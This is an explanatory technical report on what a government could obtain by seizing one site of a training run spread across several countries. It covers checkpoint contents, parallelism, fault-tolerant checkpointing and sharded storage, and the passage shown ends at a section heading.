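# What a Host State Captures from a Multi-Country AI Training Run: Checkpoint Copies, Shards, Erasure Codes and Encryption

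## What a training run stores, and what it means to seize one of its sites

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model. It starts with the model's weights set to random numbers and adjusts them over weeks or months until the model predicts its training data well. The largest runs use many thousands of accelerators (GPUs and similar chips), and at that scale failures are frequent. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) reports one interruption per 47,000 GPU-hours for the runs behind Meta's Muse Wonder models, or roughly one every half hour with 100,000 GPUs. Operators therefore save copies of the run's progress at intervals, called checkpoints, so that they don't have to start over when a machine breaks.

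When a training run spans several countries, the location of its checkpoints matters politically. Each participating data centre is a *site*, and the government on whose territory it stands is the *host state*. A host state can use police or soldiers to seize a site, and what it obtains depends largely on how the run saves its checkpoints. Nobody has published an experiment in which a government seizes such a site, so most of what follows about seizure is inferred from how the systems work.

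The example in this section is a model with 1 trillion parameters (adjustable numbers, here called weights), trained across four equal sites in four countries. The size is realistic. *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan* (Simpson, 2026) describes work on a model of 951.9 billion parameters at JUPITER, a public supercomputer in Germany. The split across four countries is more speculative.

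### What the run keeps

Training proceeds in steps. In each step the machines run a batch of data through the model, measure the error, and compute for every weight the direction in which a small change would reduce it. These directions are the gradients. A separate rule, the optimizer, turns gradients into changes to the weights. A common choice for language models is AdamW, which keeps two running averages for every weight:

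$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\, g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\, g_t^2$$

Here $g_t$ is the gradient at step $t$. The average $m$ smooths the direction of the updates, and $v$ tracks how large recent gradients have been. Each weight then moves by roughly $-\eta\, m_t/\sqrt{v_t}$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. AdamW also shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Engineers call $m$ and $v$ the optimizer's moments, and must save them along with the weights for a restarted run to continue as if it had never stopped.

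A training run keeps the weights in two formats, 16-bit and 32-bit. The accelerators do most of their arithmetic on the 16-bit copies, which are faster to work with and take half the memory. But the usual 16-bit format, BF16, carries only two or three significant digits, so rounding erases changes smaller than about 0.2% of a weight, and many updates are that small. The optimizer therefore applies its changes to a 32-bit master copy, then rounds the result to get the 16-bit weights for the next step.

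Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models*, add all this up to at least 16 bytes of memory per parameter. Wojdyla (2026), in *Expert parallelism at hero scale*, uses the same figure and gets almost 8 TiB for a model of 535 billion parameters. For the trillion-parameter example:

| Component | Bytes per parameter | Size in the example | Goes into a checkpoint? |
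|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weights | 2 | 2 TB | yes |
| 16-bit gradients | 2 | 2 TB | no |
| 32-bit master weights | 4 | 4 TB | yes |
| Two 32-bit moments | 8 | 8 TB | yes |

The gradients don't need to be saved because the next step computes new ones. That leaves 14 TB, made up of 2 TB of 16-bit weights and 12 TB of master weights and moments. The *training state*, meaning everything the operators need to continue the run, also includes step counters, random seeds and the run's position in the data, but these take up almost no space. The position records which documents the model has already seen. The training state does not include the documents themselves, so a host state would have to find them elsewhere.

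The 14 TB figure depends on the training recipe. The 16-bit weights are just the master weights after rounding, so an operator could leave them out and store only 12 TB without losing information. The run that Simpson describes combines AdamW with another optimizer, Muon, which keeps one running average per weight instead of AdamW's two. Using Muon for every weight, with the rest of the recipe unchanged, would require 10 TB. Differences of this size don't affect any of the arguments about seizure.

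The state of a very large run takes up little physical space compared with the building that produces it. A single large hard disk holds 14 TB, and Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) gives over 14 TB of pooled accelerator memory for one rack of 72 GPUs in the company's Fairwater data centres.

A component's size is also a poor guide to its value. The 16-bit weights take up only 2 TB, but they are a working model that anyone holding them can run or train further. The moments make up 8 of the 14 TB and are probably the easiest part to do without. Vooturi and colleagues set $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.99$, so $m$ mostly reflects about the last ten steps and $v$ about the last hundred. Someone who captured the weights without the moments could start both averages from zero, perhaps with a lower learning rate at first, and have usable averages after a few hundred steps. This estimate comes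 from the formulas, and a real restart might be less smooth.

### How the machines divide the work

No single accelerator can hold 14 TB, since even the B200 GPUs in Wojdyla's account have only 185 GiB each. Operators therefore have to spread the job over many machines, and how they do so determines which parts of the model are at each location.

In data parallelism, each group of machines holds the whole model and processes a different portion of the batch. The groups compute gradients, average them over the network, and all apply the same update. *Multi-Datacenter Training* (Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros, 2024) explains that this keeps the parameters identical in every replica. So if each site runs as a data-parallel group, each site holds the entire model, current to the latest step. A group doesn't have to be big. Simpson's configuration fits one replica on 384 accelerators in 96 servers,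 so a site with 100,000 such accelerators would have room for about 260 replicas.

Tensor parallelism splits the arithmetic inside each layer of the model. Each accelerator holds part of a weight matrix and must combine its partial results with those of the others at every layer, in both the forward and backward passes, which requires very fast links. In Wojdyla's setup, each GPU can send 900 GB per second to the others in its rack but only 50 GB per second to other racks. Nobody is likely to run tensor parallelism across a border, so the pieces it creates should all be at one site.

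Pipeline parallelism divides the model's layers among groups of machines. Each group passes its results to the group holding the next layers, and gradients travel back along the same path. The groups exchange data only where the model is divided, so slower links are more tolerable. Vooturi and colleagues ran a 64-layer, 220-billion-parameter model split into eight of these groups, called stages. If the four sites in the example each held a quarter of the layers, each would store about 3.5 TB of training state, and none would have a working model on its own.

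Large runs mix these methods. *Gemini* (Gemini Team, Google, 2023) describes splitting the model within "superpods" of 4,096 chips and using data parallelism between superpods, including those in different data centres. This suits a run over several sites because the chips that communicate most are closest together. It also leaves a complete model at every site.

### Training across sites already happens

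The Gemini report says Google trained its Ultra model on a fleet of accelerators "across multiple datacenters". *Gemini 2.5* (Gemini Team, 2025) reports the same approach with bigger units, using synchronous data parallelism over pods of 8,960 chips in several data centres. OpenAI did something similar for GPT-4.5. Its chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, quoted in the notes in *GPT 4.5*, explains that no single cluster had enough compute: "We had to go to multicluster training".

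Microsoft has built a dedicated fibre network, which it calls the AI WAN, to link a data centre in Wisconsin to one in Atlanta. GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?* puts the distance at roughly 700 miles. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes the aim as several sites working on one training job. Microsoft built the network mostly because, according to *Infinite scale*, the largest jobs are outgrowing the power and space of any single facility.

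The distance between sites can limit training speed. In 2024, Patel and colleagues put the round trip for light in fibre between the US coasts at 43 milliseconds and thought ordinary synchronous training would struggle with that delay. In an NVIDIA test, however, training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres about 1,000 km apart ran at over 96% of its single-site speed. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* examines a much larger hypothetical run, which would use 10 gigawatts across 23 sites in the eastern United States with 4,800 km of fibre between them.

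In Epoch AI's calculation, each site holds a copy of a 72-trillion-parameter model, and the sites exchange gradients once per step. A step takes about 4.8 seconds of computing. Light takes 24 milliseconds to cross the network, and the whole exchange takes about 220 milliseconds over links of 6 petabits per second. Even if none of the exchange overlaps with the computing, it slows the run by less than 5%. The network adds less than 1% to the cost of building the data centres.

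The trillion-parameter example has 1/72 as many parameters, so with steps of the same length it would need links of about 83 terabits per second. Epoch AI gives the capacity of MAREA, a single transatlantic cable, as 200 terabits per second, so the four sites could be on different continents if bandwidth were the only constraint.

Other training algorithms let the replicas synchronise far less often, in many cases cutting traffic by a factor of up to 500 (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, 2025). Decoupled DiLoCo, a later design of this kind, lets the remaining sites keep training when one fails. The startups Prime Intellect and Nous Research used such methods to train models of around 10 billion parameters on GPUs on different continents, over ordinary internet connections. The models did worse on benchmarks than others of their size, though Kryś and colleagues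 think it is unclear how much that reflects the method's potential.

Those small models are the clearest cases of training across borders. The larger examples stayed within one country, or their operators haven't said whether they did. Microsoft's linked sites are all in the United States, as are the others it plans to connect. Epoch AI's 23 sites are also all in the United States. Epoch AI describes the buildings that trained Gemini 2.5 as near one another, which fits Patel and colleagues' map of Google's campuses, clustered around Columbus, Ohio, and along the border of Iowa and Nebraska. Kryś and colleagues note that the distances between the GPT-4.5 sites are not public. JUPITER is a single machine in Germany, although the consortium that uses it includes an Italian company, Domyn.

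Many developers would rather train at a single site. Meta trained Muse Wonder in a group of buildings in Ohio that Lee and colleagues describe as functioning like a single machine, and it plans to expand the site to about a million GPUs. Epoch AI also expects companies to prefer large single campuses for as long as they can get the power, partly because distributed runs complicate checkpointing and scheduling. A frontier run across four countries is therefore an extrapolation. The technical obstacles look much the same as for a run across four American states, but the legal and political ones differ.

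### Why the host state matters

Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) describes what changes when a developer builds data centres abroad. It takes an American point of view and was prompted by plans for very large data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. It opens with a case from 1 March 2026, when Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services facilities in the Middle East.

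Some of the risks Brookings describes would exist anywhere. A frontier training site concentrates chips, software, training data and model weights in one place, which attracts foreign intelligence services and gives insiders something to steal. A foreign location adds others. The host state may have legal powers to compel the company to disclose data or change how it operates, and Brookings points out that this applies to close allies too. Because a data centre is expensive and slow to replace, the host also gains leverage over time, which it could use in a diplomatic dispute. No agreement with the host can guarantee the physical safety of the building.

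The Brookings paper is a scoping paper, the first in a series, and leaves the likelihood of each scenario to later work. It argues that the useful question is which assets and workloads can go to which jurisdictions, and under what conditions, rather than whether to put frontier infrastructure abroad at all. Checkpoint storage affects the answer because two sites with the same chips and the same workload can expose very different assets to their hosts if one keeps the full training state on its disks and the other keeps a quarter of it, or keeps all of it in a form nobody on the territory can read.

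Brookings considers one country's assets on another's soil, but in the four-country example every participant is a host state. Each therefore has reason to ask what the other three could take.

### Cold, live and assisted seizure

In a *cold seizure*, the host state obtains the hardware after it has lost power. Accelerator memory and host memory (the servers' ordinary RAM) lose their contents without power, so the state gets only what the site wrote to disk: checkpoints, code, logs and perhaps training data. An encrypted checkpoint stays encrypted unless the key is also on a disk.

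In a *live seizure*, the host state takes control while the machines are still running. It gets the disks and also has a chance to copy whatever is in memory at that moment, which can include the current weights and any keys the machines are using. How much it could extract from memory is harder to determine.

A live seizure is also more fragile, because the machines have to stay powered. An operator with a few minutes' warning can shut them down, and a careless host state can do so by accident. According to *Infinite scale*, Microsoft's Atlanta site relies on a dependable grid connection and has no on-site generation or battery backup for its GPUs. If a government cut the electricity at such a site to pressure the operator, it would probably erase the memory it hoped to read.

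Local staff can help with either kind of seizure. Technicians know which racks hold which part of the run, and administrators have passwords. They may cooperate willingly or because a court orders them to, and an insider may secretly copy checkpoints for months before the seizure. But staff can only hand over the access they have. If an administrator's credentials open the local storage but the decryption key is in another country, the host state can get only ciphertext by pressuring the administrator. Staff help therefore matters most where operators have given people at the site broad authority, which they often do because it makes repairs faster.

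### What to ask of each storage policy

The operators of the four-country run could store a full copy of the checkpoint at every site. They could give each site a shard, a readable part of the state. They could use an erasure code, which turns the checkpoint into fragments such that any sufficiently large subset can rebuild it. Or they could store ciphertext and keep the keys abroad (one proposal would divide a model's encrypted weights among countries). The same questions apply to all of these:

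- What share of the training state does the host state capture? In the example this runs from nothing to 14 TB. It matters which part it is as well as how much, since 2 TB of 16-bit weights are worth more than 8 TB of moments.
- Can the host state read it? A complete checkpoint in ciphertext may be useless without the key, while a readable quarter of the layers gives away the architecture and a good deal of expensive training, even though it won't run as a model.
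- How recent is it? If the whole run takes 100 days, a checkpoint that is a day old costs the host state 1% of the progress. Near the end of the run, even a checkpoint from the week before is most of the finished product.
- Can the host state resume training from it? That takes a usable state, the code, suitable data and enough compute. With only its own site, the host has a quarter of the original capacity, so 60 remaining days of training become about 240 unless it finds more accelerators.
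- Can the other three countries carry on without the site? They need a complete training state among them. If they have one, they lose a quarter of their compute, and the same 60 days become about 80.

The goals behind the last two questions conflict. The simplest way to ensure that any three countries can continue the run is to keep a full copy at every site, but this gives each host state everything it needs to continue alone, apart from compute and data.

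## Why fault tolerance puts full copies at every site

Large training runs fail often. Each failure wipes out the work done since the last good copy of the training state and delays the run while that copy loads. Links between countries are much slower than links inside a building, so a copy stored abroad takes a long time to load. For fast recovery, each site should therefore store the whole training state, which in the four-country example puts 14 TB on disks in all four host states.

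Fault tolerance is a weaker reason to keep a full copy at every site than it seems. Most failures destroy only one machine's part of the state, and a site can replace that part without keeping a full copy on disk. Failures are frequent, though, and recovering from an old or distant copy is slow.

### How often large runs fail

The best-known figures on training interruptions come from Meta's training of Llama 3, a model family released in 2024. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the job stopped 466 times in 54 days. Of these stops, 419 were unexpected, an average of one every 3.1 hours. GPU faults caused 58.7% of those unexpected stops.

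Meta's newer runs seem to fail about as often per GPU. At the rate Meta reports for Muse Wonder, a cluster of 16,000 GPUs, roughly the size Meta used for Llama 3, would stop every 2.9 hours. But clusters have grown, and one with the million GPUs that Meta plans for its Ohio site would stop more than once every three minutes. *Train large-scale machine learning models on GKE with Multi-Tier Checkpointing*, part of Google Cloud's customer documentation, describes interruptions to jobs on thousands of machines as "potentially hourly".

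Han and colleagues sort failures by what they destroy. When software crashes, the machine keeps running and its memory survives. When a machine breaks, the contents of its memory are lost. Rarely, a whole rack loses power or cooling, and every machine in it loses its memory at once. A run across several countries can also lose an entire site to a grid failure, a war or a seizure.

### How often to save

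Frequent saving reduces the work lost in a failure but takes time away from training. Suppose training pauses for $C$ seconds at each save, the run saves every $T$ seconds, and failures come every $M$ seconds on average. Saving then takes up $C/T$ of the time. A failure strikes, on average, halfway between two saves, which adds $T/(2M)$ in repeated work:

$$\text{share of time lost} \approx \frac{C}{T} + \frac{T}{2M}$$

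The sum is smallest at $T = \sqrt{2CM}$, a rule that John W. Young published in 1974. With a 30-second pause and three hours between failures, the best interval is $\sqrt{2 \times 30 \times 10{,}800} \approx 805$ seconds, or about 13 minutes. The run then loses about 7.5% of its time, half to saving and half to repeated work. If failures come every half hour instead, the best interval falls to 5.5 minutes and the loss rises to 18%.

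Only the pause counts as $C$, so operators try to shorten it. By default, MaxText, Google's open-source code for training language models, stops training just long enough to capture the state, then writes it to storage in the background, according to its *Emergency checkpointing*. With a 3-second pause and half an hour between failures, the loss would be about 6%.

The formula leaves out the time needed to load a checkpoint after a failure. If loading takes $R$ seconds and $R$ is small compared with $M$, it adds roughly $R/M$ to the loss. This doesn't change the best interval, but it can easily become the largest part of the loss, and it depends on where the copy is stored.

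### Moving the state across a border

The example's 14 TB (112 terabits) takes about 19 minutes to transfer over a link of 100 gigabits per second (Gbit/s) and 3.1 hours over a 10 Gbit/s link. If every failure meant fetching the whole state from abroad, with three hours of training between failures, the run would spend 9% of its time waiting on the faster link, which few operators would like, and about half on the slower one, which none would accept.

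Writing a copy abroad takes as long as reading one. At 10 Gbit/s, a site can send a new checkpoint every 3.1 hours at best. At that rate, the newest complete copy abroad is between 3.1 and 6.2 hours old.

But whether the links are this slow depends on how often the sites synchronise. With the synchronous design that Epoch AI costed, the four sites would need links of about 83 terabits per second just to exchange gradients. Those links could carry 14 TB in under two seconds, if the machines at each end could keep up. The transfer problem arises in runs that synchronise rarely, because their operators can manage with slow links and will probably buy nothing faster.

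Most failures also require moving far less than 14 TB. In Simpson's configuration, one replica of a model of about this size fills 96 servers, so each server would hold roughly 146 GB of the state. If one server fails, the other 95 can restore the last checkpoint from copies in their own memory, and only the replacement has to fetch its share. Fetching 146 GB from abroad takes 12 seconds at 100 Gbit/s or two minutes at 10 Gbit/s, compared with a few seconds from a neighbouring rack.

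### Copies in the memory of nearby machines

Checkpointing systems exploit this by keeping recent copies close to where failures happen. One of the earlier ones, GEMINI, shares only its name with Google's models. In Han and colleagues' account, each machine saves its part of the state to its own host memory and to that of a peer. GEMINI sends the data in small chunks during moments when training leaves the network idle. A replacement machine loads from the peer. If both machines lose power, both copies disappear. (Other systems spread coded fragments over several peers instead of whole copies.)

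TierCheck, Han and colleagues' own system, adds slower and safer storage behind the memory copies. Every step, it saves a compressed record of the gradients to local memory and to a machine in the same rack. It also saves a complete checkpoint at regular intervals (every 50 steps in most of the tests), which it copies to the same two places and then to remote storage in the background. To recover, it loads the newest complete checkpoint from the nearest place that still has one and replays the gradients recorded since.

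In tests on 16 GPUs with models of 20 billion parameters, TierCheck recovered in about 9 seconds after a software crash, 18 seconds after the loss of a machine, and 24 to 26 seconds after a simulated rack failure. Three existing systems, which loaded from shared storage in every case, took 33 to 64 seconds. In tests with models of 40 billion parameters, TierCheck slowed training by 11 to 15% when it saved at every step.

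These results come from a small cluster whose "remote" storage was on a 400 Gbit/s network. At 14 bytes per parameter, a 20-billion-parameter model has 280 GB of state. Sending that takes about six seconds at 400 Gbit/s, but would take nearly four minutes over a 10 Gbit/s link to another country. The fallback for rack failures therefore works well only if the storage is nearby, which is probably the best technical argument for putting disks at every site.

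Google Cloud offers a similar arrangement to its customers. MaxText's *Multi-tier checkpointing* and the Google Cloud documentation describe how it works:

1. Each machine writes its own shard of the checkpoint to a RAM disk, a part of memory that programs can use like a disk. MaxText's sample command does this every 10 steps.
2. A separate service copies the shards to the memory of other machines in the cluster.
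3. At longer intervals, the service also copies them to Cloud Storage, Google's durable storage product. Google recommends an interval of 30 minutes or more.
4. After a failure, the service refills the RAM disk of each machine that needs it, from a peer if possible and from Cloud Storage otherwise.

In emergency checkpointing, a simpler variant, the training program writes the durable copies itself. MaxText's default is one every 10,000 steps, or about every 13 hours with the 4.8-second steps in Epoch AI's calculation. Operators can tolerate such a long gap because they expect to need the durable copy only if the whole cluster fails.

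In both variants the operator chooses where the durable copy goes. MaxText's sample settings allow for a storage bucket in the same region as the accelerators, which makes saving and loading fast, but it can also be elsewhere. Google's system would still handle most failures from memory if the durable copy were in another country.

### Decoupled DiLoCo

A run over several sites must also be able to keep going when one site drops out, and to bring that site back. In April 2026 Google published a method for this in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026). DiLoCo stands for "distributed low-communication". The method divides the accelerators into groups called learners, and each learner trains a complete copy of the model on its own share of the data. In the four-country example, each site would naturally be one learner.

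A program called the syncer, which runs on ordinary processors, keeps the learners synchronised. In the experiments, the model had 24 fragments and the syncer synchronised one per step, so it covered the whole model every 24 steps. For each fragment, it collects the learners' versions, measures how far they have moved from the last shared version, and averages the changes, giving more weight to learners that have processed more data. A second optimizer applies the average, and the syncer sends the result back to all the learners, which keep training in the meantime. The syncer waits briefly for every learner's version of the fragment but needs only one, so if a learner stops, the rest can continue.

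A learner that stops only briefly can resume from its own slightly outdated state, and the usual flow of fragments brings it up to date. After a longer absence, it has to get a new copy:

1. The returning learner connects to the syncer and waits for a fragment, which comes with a timestamp.
2. It sends that timestamp to a healthy learner and asks for a copy of the state.
3. The healthy learner keeps training until it has received an update with the same timestamp, then sends its weights and optimizer state.
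4. The returning learner stores any fragments that arrive during the transfer. When the transfer ends it applies them and joins in.

This procedure works only if every learner has the complete weights and optimizer state to send, and it gives that state to any learner that joins. The team tested adding spare computing capacity for part of a run, going from 4 learners to as many as 16. At the maximum, a 2-billion-parameter model finished training in 62% of the usual time. If the spare capacity were in other countries, each country would receive the entire training state, even if it took part for only one night.

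The returning learner has at most one full synchronisation cycle, 24 steps in the experiments, to complete the transfer before the healthy learners have to wait. It needs three 32-bit values per parameter (the weight and the two moments), which is 12 TB for the trillion-parameter example. Moving that in 24 steps of 4.8 seconds would require a link of about 830 Gbit/s. At 100 Gbit/s the transfer would take 16 minutes, or 200 steps. A real run of this size would need faster links or a longer cycle, or the healthy learners would have to wait.

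To measure the benefit, Douillard and colleagues simulated failures and calculated *goodput*, the share of computing time that goes into useful training. They assumed each chip fails once a year. After a failure, "elastic" training can pause to reorganise and then continue on fewer chips.

| Simulated chips | One group, not elastic | One group, elastic | 4 learners | 8 learners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
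| 150,000 | 72% | 88% | 96% | 98% |
| 1.2 million | 27% | 58% | 82% | 88% |
| 2.4 million | 18% | 40% | 73% | 80% |

More learners help because a failure interrupts only the learner it hits. With four learners, at least one was training 99% of the time or more, even with 2.4 million chips.

The assumed failure rate is much higher than Meta's, which is one failure per GPU every 47,000 hours, or more than five years. The row for 150,000 chips therefore has about as many failures as 800,000 GPUs would at Meta's rate. This makes the top row the most relevant to what companies are likely to build soon, and there four learners gain 8 percentage points over ordinary elastic training. Google DeepMind's announcement, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), compares 88% with 27%, using 1.2 million chips and a baseline without elasticity. The elastic baseline reaches 58% at that scale.

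The models performed about as well as those from ordinary training. A 5-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens, with failures simulated for 1.2 million chips, averaged 69.8 on text benchmarks and 58.6 on image benchmarks. A model trained with elastic data parallelism averaged 69.7 and 59.4.

The team also trained a 12-billion-parameter model with eight learners in four regions of the United States, connected by links that Douillard puts at 2 to 5 Gbit/s. Steps took about as long as with all the learners in one data centre, while conventional data parallelism over the same links was more than 10 to 20 times slower. Douillard and colleagues call this comparison "somewhat contrived", since a serious conventional run would reserve enough bandwidth in advance. The result still shows that training can work over links far too slow for frequent checkpoint transfers. Sending a 14 TB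 checkpoint over them would take 6 to 16 hours.

Decoupled DiLoCo therefore supports only part of the case for full copies. Every site holds the complete state in its machines' memory because each site trains the whole model. A site that returns after a long absence gets its state from another site's learner, not from its own disks. Each learner also writes checkpoints to its own directory, mainly in case the whole system has to restart, but the design doesn't require that directory to be in the learner's own country.

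### Losing whole sites in March 2026

The drone strikes on Amazon Web Services in March 2026 are a recent case of several sites failing together. Bloomberg Government reported in *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) that drones hit two facilities in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) directly and that a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. At one of the UAE facilities, the fire department shut off both the mains power and the generators, according to The Stack. A training run there would have lost every copy it held in memory, including those on peer machines.

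AWS divides each region into availability zones, separate data centres that can back one another up. Many customers had planned for the loss of one zone. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that those plans failed because strikes disabled two of the UAE region's three zones at once. Customers were responsible for any backups farther away.

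AWS's status page, quoted in W.Media's *AWS Bahrain region experiencing disruption amidst ongoing war*, advised customers to move their workloads out of the region, carry out their disaster recovery plans and restore from backups in other regions. ThaiCERT's *Drone Attacks on AWS Data Centers in the Middle East* (2026) lists the suggested destinations as the United States, Europe and Asia-Pacific, depending on customers' operational and regulatory requirements. The regulatory condition could matter a great deal for a multi-country training run, because a host state that forbids the export of checkpoints would also prevent the operators from protecting them by keeping backups abroad.

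By September, AWS had announced that it could not restore data held only in one of the UAE zones, and its Bahrain region was effectively offline, as Haranas reports in *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (2026). InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) reports that the damage in Bahrain covered several zones and was more than AWS had designed its multi-zone services to withstand. AWS said that most customers had resumed operations in other regions, either from backups or by copying data that was still accessible.

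Two lessons carry over to training runs. Extra copies in the same country may not survive a war, but they do give the host state more places to find one. The customers needed a usable copy somewhere out of range, but they didn't need one in every AWS region.

### Whether every site needs its own copy

The four-country run needs full copies at two sites to survive the loss of any one site, and at three sites to survive the loss of any two. Two copies take 28 TB in total, compared with 56 TB for copies at all four sites. Four copies protect against losing three sites at once, but the run would then also have lost three quarters of its computing power, which would probably be a bigger problem than storage. If there are only two copies, they shouldn't be in neighbouring countries, because the strikes hit two countries in the same week. Erasure codes can provide the same protection without a full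 copy at any site.

If only two of the four sites keep copies on disk, the other two have to fetch the training state from abroad when they can't recover it from memory. The table shows the estimated extra delay, assuming the sites run in data parallel.

| Event | Who waits | At 100 Gbit/s | At 10 Gbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| One machine breaks | Nobody, since a peer at the site has a copy | none | none |
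| A site without a stored copy loses power | That site, while the others train | 19 minutes | 3.1 hours |
| The whole run returns to an older checkpoint | All four sites | 19 minutes | 3.1 hours |

If a site lost power once a month, the slower link would cost about 0.1% of the run's total computing time, because only a quarter of the capacity would be waiting. If the whole run had to return to an older checkpoint once a month, the cost would be about 0.4%. These frequencies are guesses, but they would have to be wrong by a factor of ten or more before the delay became a serious expense. (This ignores the method's own limits, such as the 24-step rule in Decoupled DiLoCo, which could make healthy sites wait too.)

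To save memory, operators often divide the optimizer state among the replicas at a site, so each replica holds the whole model but only part of the moments. TierCheck keeps its peer copies in the same rack as the originals, so a rack failure could destroy the site's only copies of some moments. The site would then need to fetch those moments from storage or from another country, though they would total much less than 14 TB.

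So fault tolerance is a strong reason to keep copies in memory at every site and at least two durable copies far apart, but only a weak reason to keep a full copy on every site's disks. The other reasons for a full copy on local disks are mostly convenience. It is simple to manage, lets the site restart quickly, and remains available when the international links are down.

There may also be a political reason. A country whose site has to fetch the training state from abroad depends on the others to send it. Partners who don't fully trust each other might each insist on a full copy in case the others cut them off.

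### What a seized site's disks hold

If the operators keep full copies at every site, a cold seizure gives the host state a complete 14 TB checkpoint, which it can read unless the operators have encrypted it. The copies on RAM disks are lost when the power goes off, but this matters little because the durable copies are recent. With backups every 30 minutes, the newest durable copy is at most about half an hour old, plus the time it took to write. With MaxText's default setting for emergency checkpointing, it could be 13 hours old, or about 0.5% of a 100-day run.

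An orderly shutdown could make the captured copy newer. MaxText has a setting for planned maintenance, off by default, that saves a checkpoint to durable storage when the system warns the training program that it is about to stop. If operators have turned this setting on and shut down a site normally as soldiers arrive, they may save the latest training state to the disks the soldiers are about to take.

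The same storage probably also holds much of what the host state needs to use the checkpoint. In MaxText's setup, the training machines write their configuration files, metrics and logs to the same bucket as the checkpoints. The configuration files specify the model's architecture and training settings. The training data and code may be stored elsewhere.

There will usually be older checkpoints too, because the latest ones are sometimes faulty and operators need something to fall back on. MaxText describes how to restart a job from a chosen earlier backup. Google's multi-tier system never deletes anything from Cloud Storage. At one backup every 30 minutes, the example run would accumulate 4,800 checkpoints in 100 days, or 67 petabytes, so its operators would have to delete most of them. Google Cloud's sample schedule keeps 24 hourly backups, 7 daily ones, 5 weekly ones and every monthly one,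 which for the example run is up to about 40 checkpoints and 550 TB per site. TierCheck, by contrast, deletes older copies once a new complete checkpoint is safe in remote storage, so its storage use stays roughly constant.

For a host state that already has the newest checkpoint, the older ones are mostly a reserve in case that one is damaged or incomplete. They might also show how the developers changed the training settings, and they would let the host state branch off from an earlier point with its own data. They matter more if the operators delete some checkpoints before losing the site. Under Google's sample schedule, deleting only the newest backup would leave one about an hour older, setting the host state back by 0.04% of a 100-day run.

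## Sharded checkpoints: split between machines or between countries

Large training runs almost always save their checkpoints in shards. A shard is the part of the training state that one machine or one site holds, stored as is, so anyone who has it can read the numbers in it. A checkpoint may be split between machines, with each saving its own part, and all the parts may be on disks in the same building. It may also be split between countries, so that no country has all the parts.

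Engineers usually use "sharded checkpoint" to mean one split between machines, which they do for speed. If the example's 14 TB checkpoint is split into a thousand files at one site, that site still holds a full copy.

### How machines save and load a checkpoint in pieces

Even a small model's checkpoint is split into many files. *DataStates-LLM* (Maurya, Rafique and colleagues, 2026) lists those for a 13-billion-parameter model on 16 GPUs: 172 files of 16-bit weights (25 GB), 16 files of optimizer state (148 GB) and 16 files of settings and bookkeeping.

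Gaffney, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Orbax*, describe how Google's checkpointing library of that name saves such a checkpoint:

1. Each machine works out which shards on its accelerators it has to save, so that no two machines save the same data, and copies them to its host memory. Training then continues.
2. In the background, each machine writes its shards to its own subdirectory inside a temporary directory.
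3. When all the machines have finished, one of them merges their lists of contents into a single index. The index points to the data where it already is, so nothing has to move.
4. Orbax marks the checkpoint as complete. If a power cut interrupts the save before this step, the software ignores the unfinished files and uses the previous checkpoint.

PyTorch's *Distributed Checkpoint* (2022), the documentation for a similar tool, describes the same division of labour. Each process saves only the shards it holds, and every checkpoint has at least one file per process.

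The index makes the shards usable on other hardware. *ByteCheckpoint* (Wan, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes the index in ByteDance's system, which records the name of the full tensor each shard belongs to (a weight matrix, for example), the shard's position within that tensor, and the bytes it occupies in a particular file. An entry might show that the first 33.6 MB of a file are the first 1,024 rows of a matrix in layer 12.

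To load the checkpoint, each machine determines which part of each tensor it needs, uses the index to find the shards that contain that part, and reads those bytes. The checkpoint can be loaded onto a different number or arrangement of machines from the one that saved it, which engineers call resharding.

In an example from Gaffney and colleagues, 64 accelerators hold a matrix as a grid of shards with 16 rows and 4 columns. If 16 accelerators load the matrix as 16 horizontal strips, each strip consists of four whole shards side by side. If 64 accelerators load it as 64 thinner strips, each strip crosses four shards but needs only a quarter of each, so the machine reads four times as much data as it keeps. Saving the shards in smaller chunks avoids this extra reading.

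Loading is fast even in the wasteful case. A 70-billion-parameter model took 16 seconds to load onto its original layout of 128 accelerators. Loading it onto 32 took 14 seconds with small chunks and 34 seconds without them. Even if a 14 TB checkpoint took a hundred times as long as the slowest of these loads, a captor would wait less than an hour.

Resharding is also routine. Wan and colleagues counted almost 35,000 cases on ByteDance's platform in six months, about 190 a day. Most were done to evaluate models or move them to a later stage of training, and 1,870 were done to resume pre-training on a different layout. Before ByteCheckpoint, ByteDance's engineers rearranged the files with their own scripts, which took 31 minutes on average when they were resuming training.

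A host state that has all the pieces therefore doesn't need to rebuild the original cluster. PyTorch can load a checkpoint in a single process, so the captor could inspect it on one server with enough memory. PyTorch doesn't guarantee that new versions can read checkpoints from old ones, but the right version is probably on the seized machines.

Keeping the index abroad would be a weak defence. In Orbax, the machines can also record the shapes of their own arrays and shards. In ByteCheckpoint, the index stays the same throughout a training session, so an old copy works with the newest files. Since the software derives the index from the parallel layout, someone with the code and the launch settings could probably regenerate it.

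Besides weights and moments, the files may contain the state of the data loader. ByteCheckpoint saves this state, including the paths to the source datasets, their sampling proportions, and a buffer of training data that the loader has read but not yet used. Wan and colleagues mention a loader with about 1 GB of state. A captured checkpoint can therefore include a small sample of the training data.

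### Sites that shard internally and still hold everything

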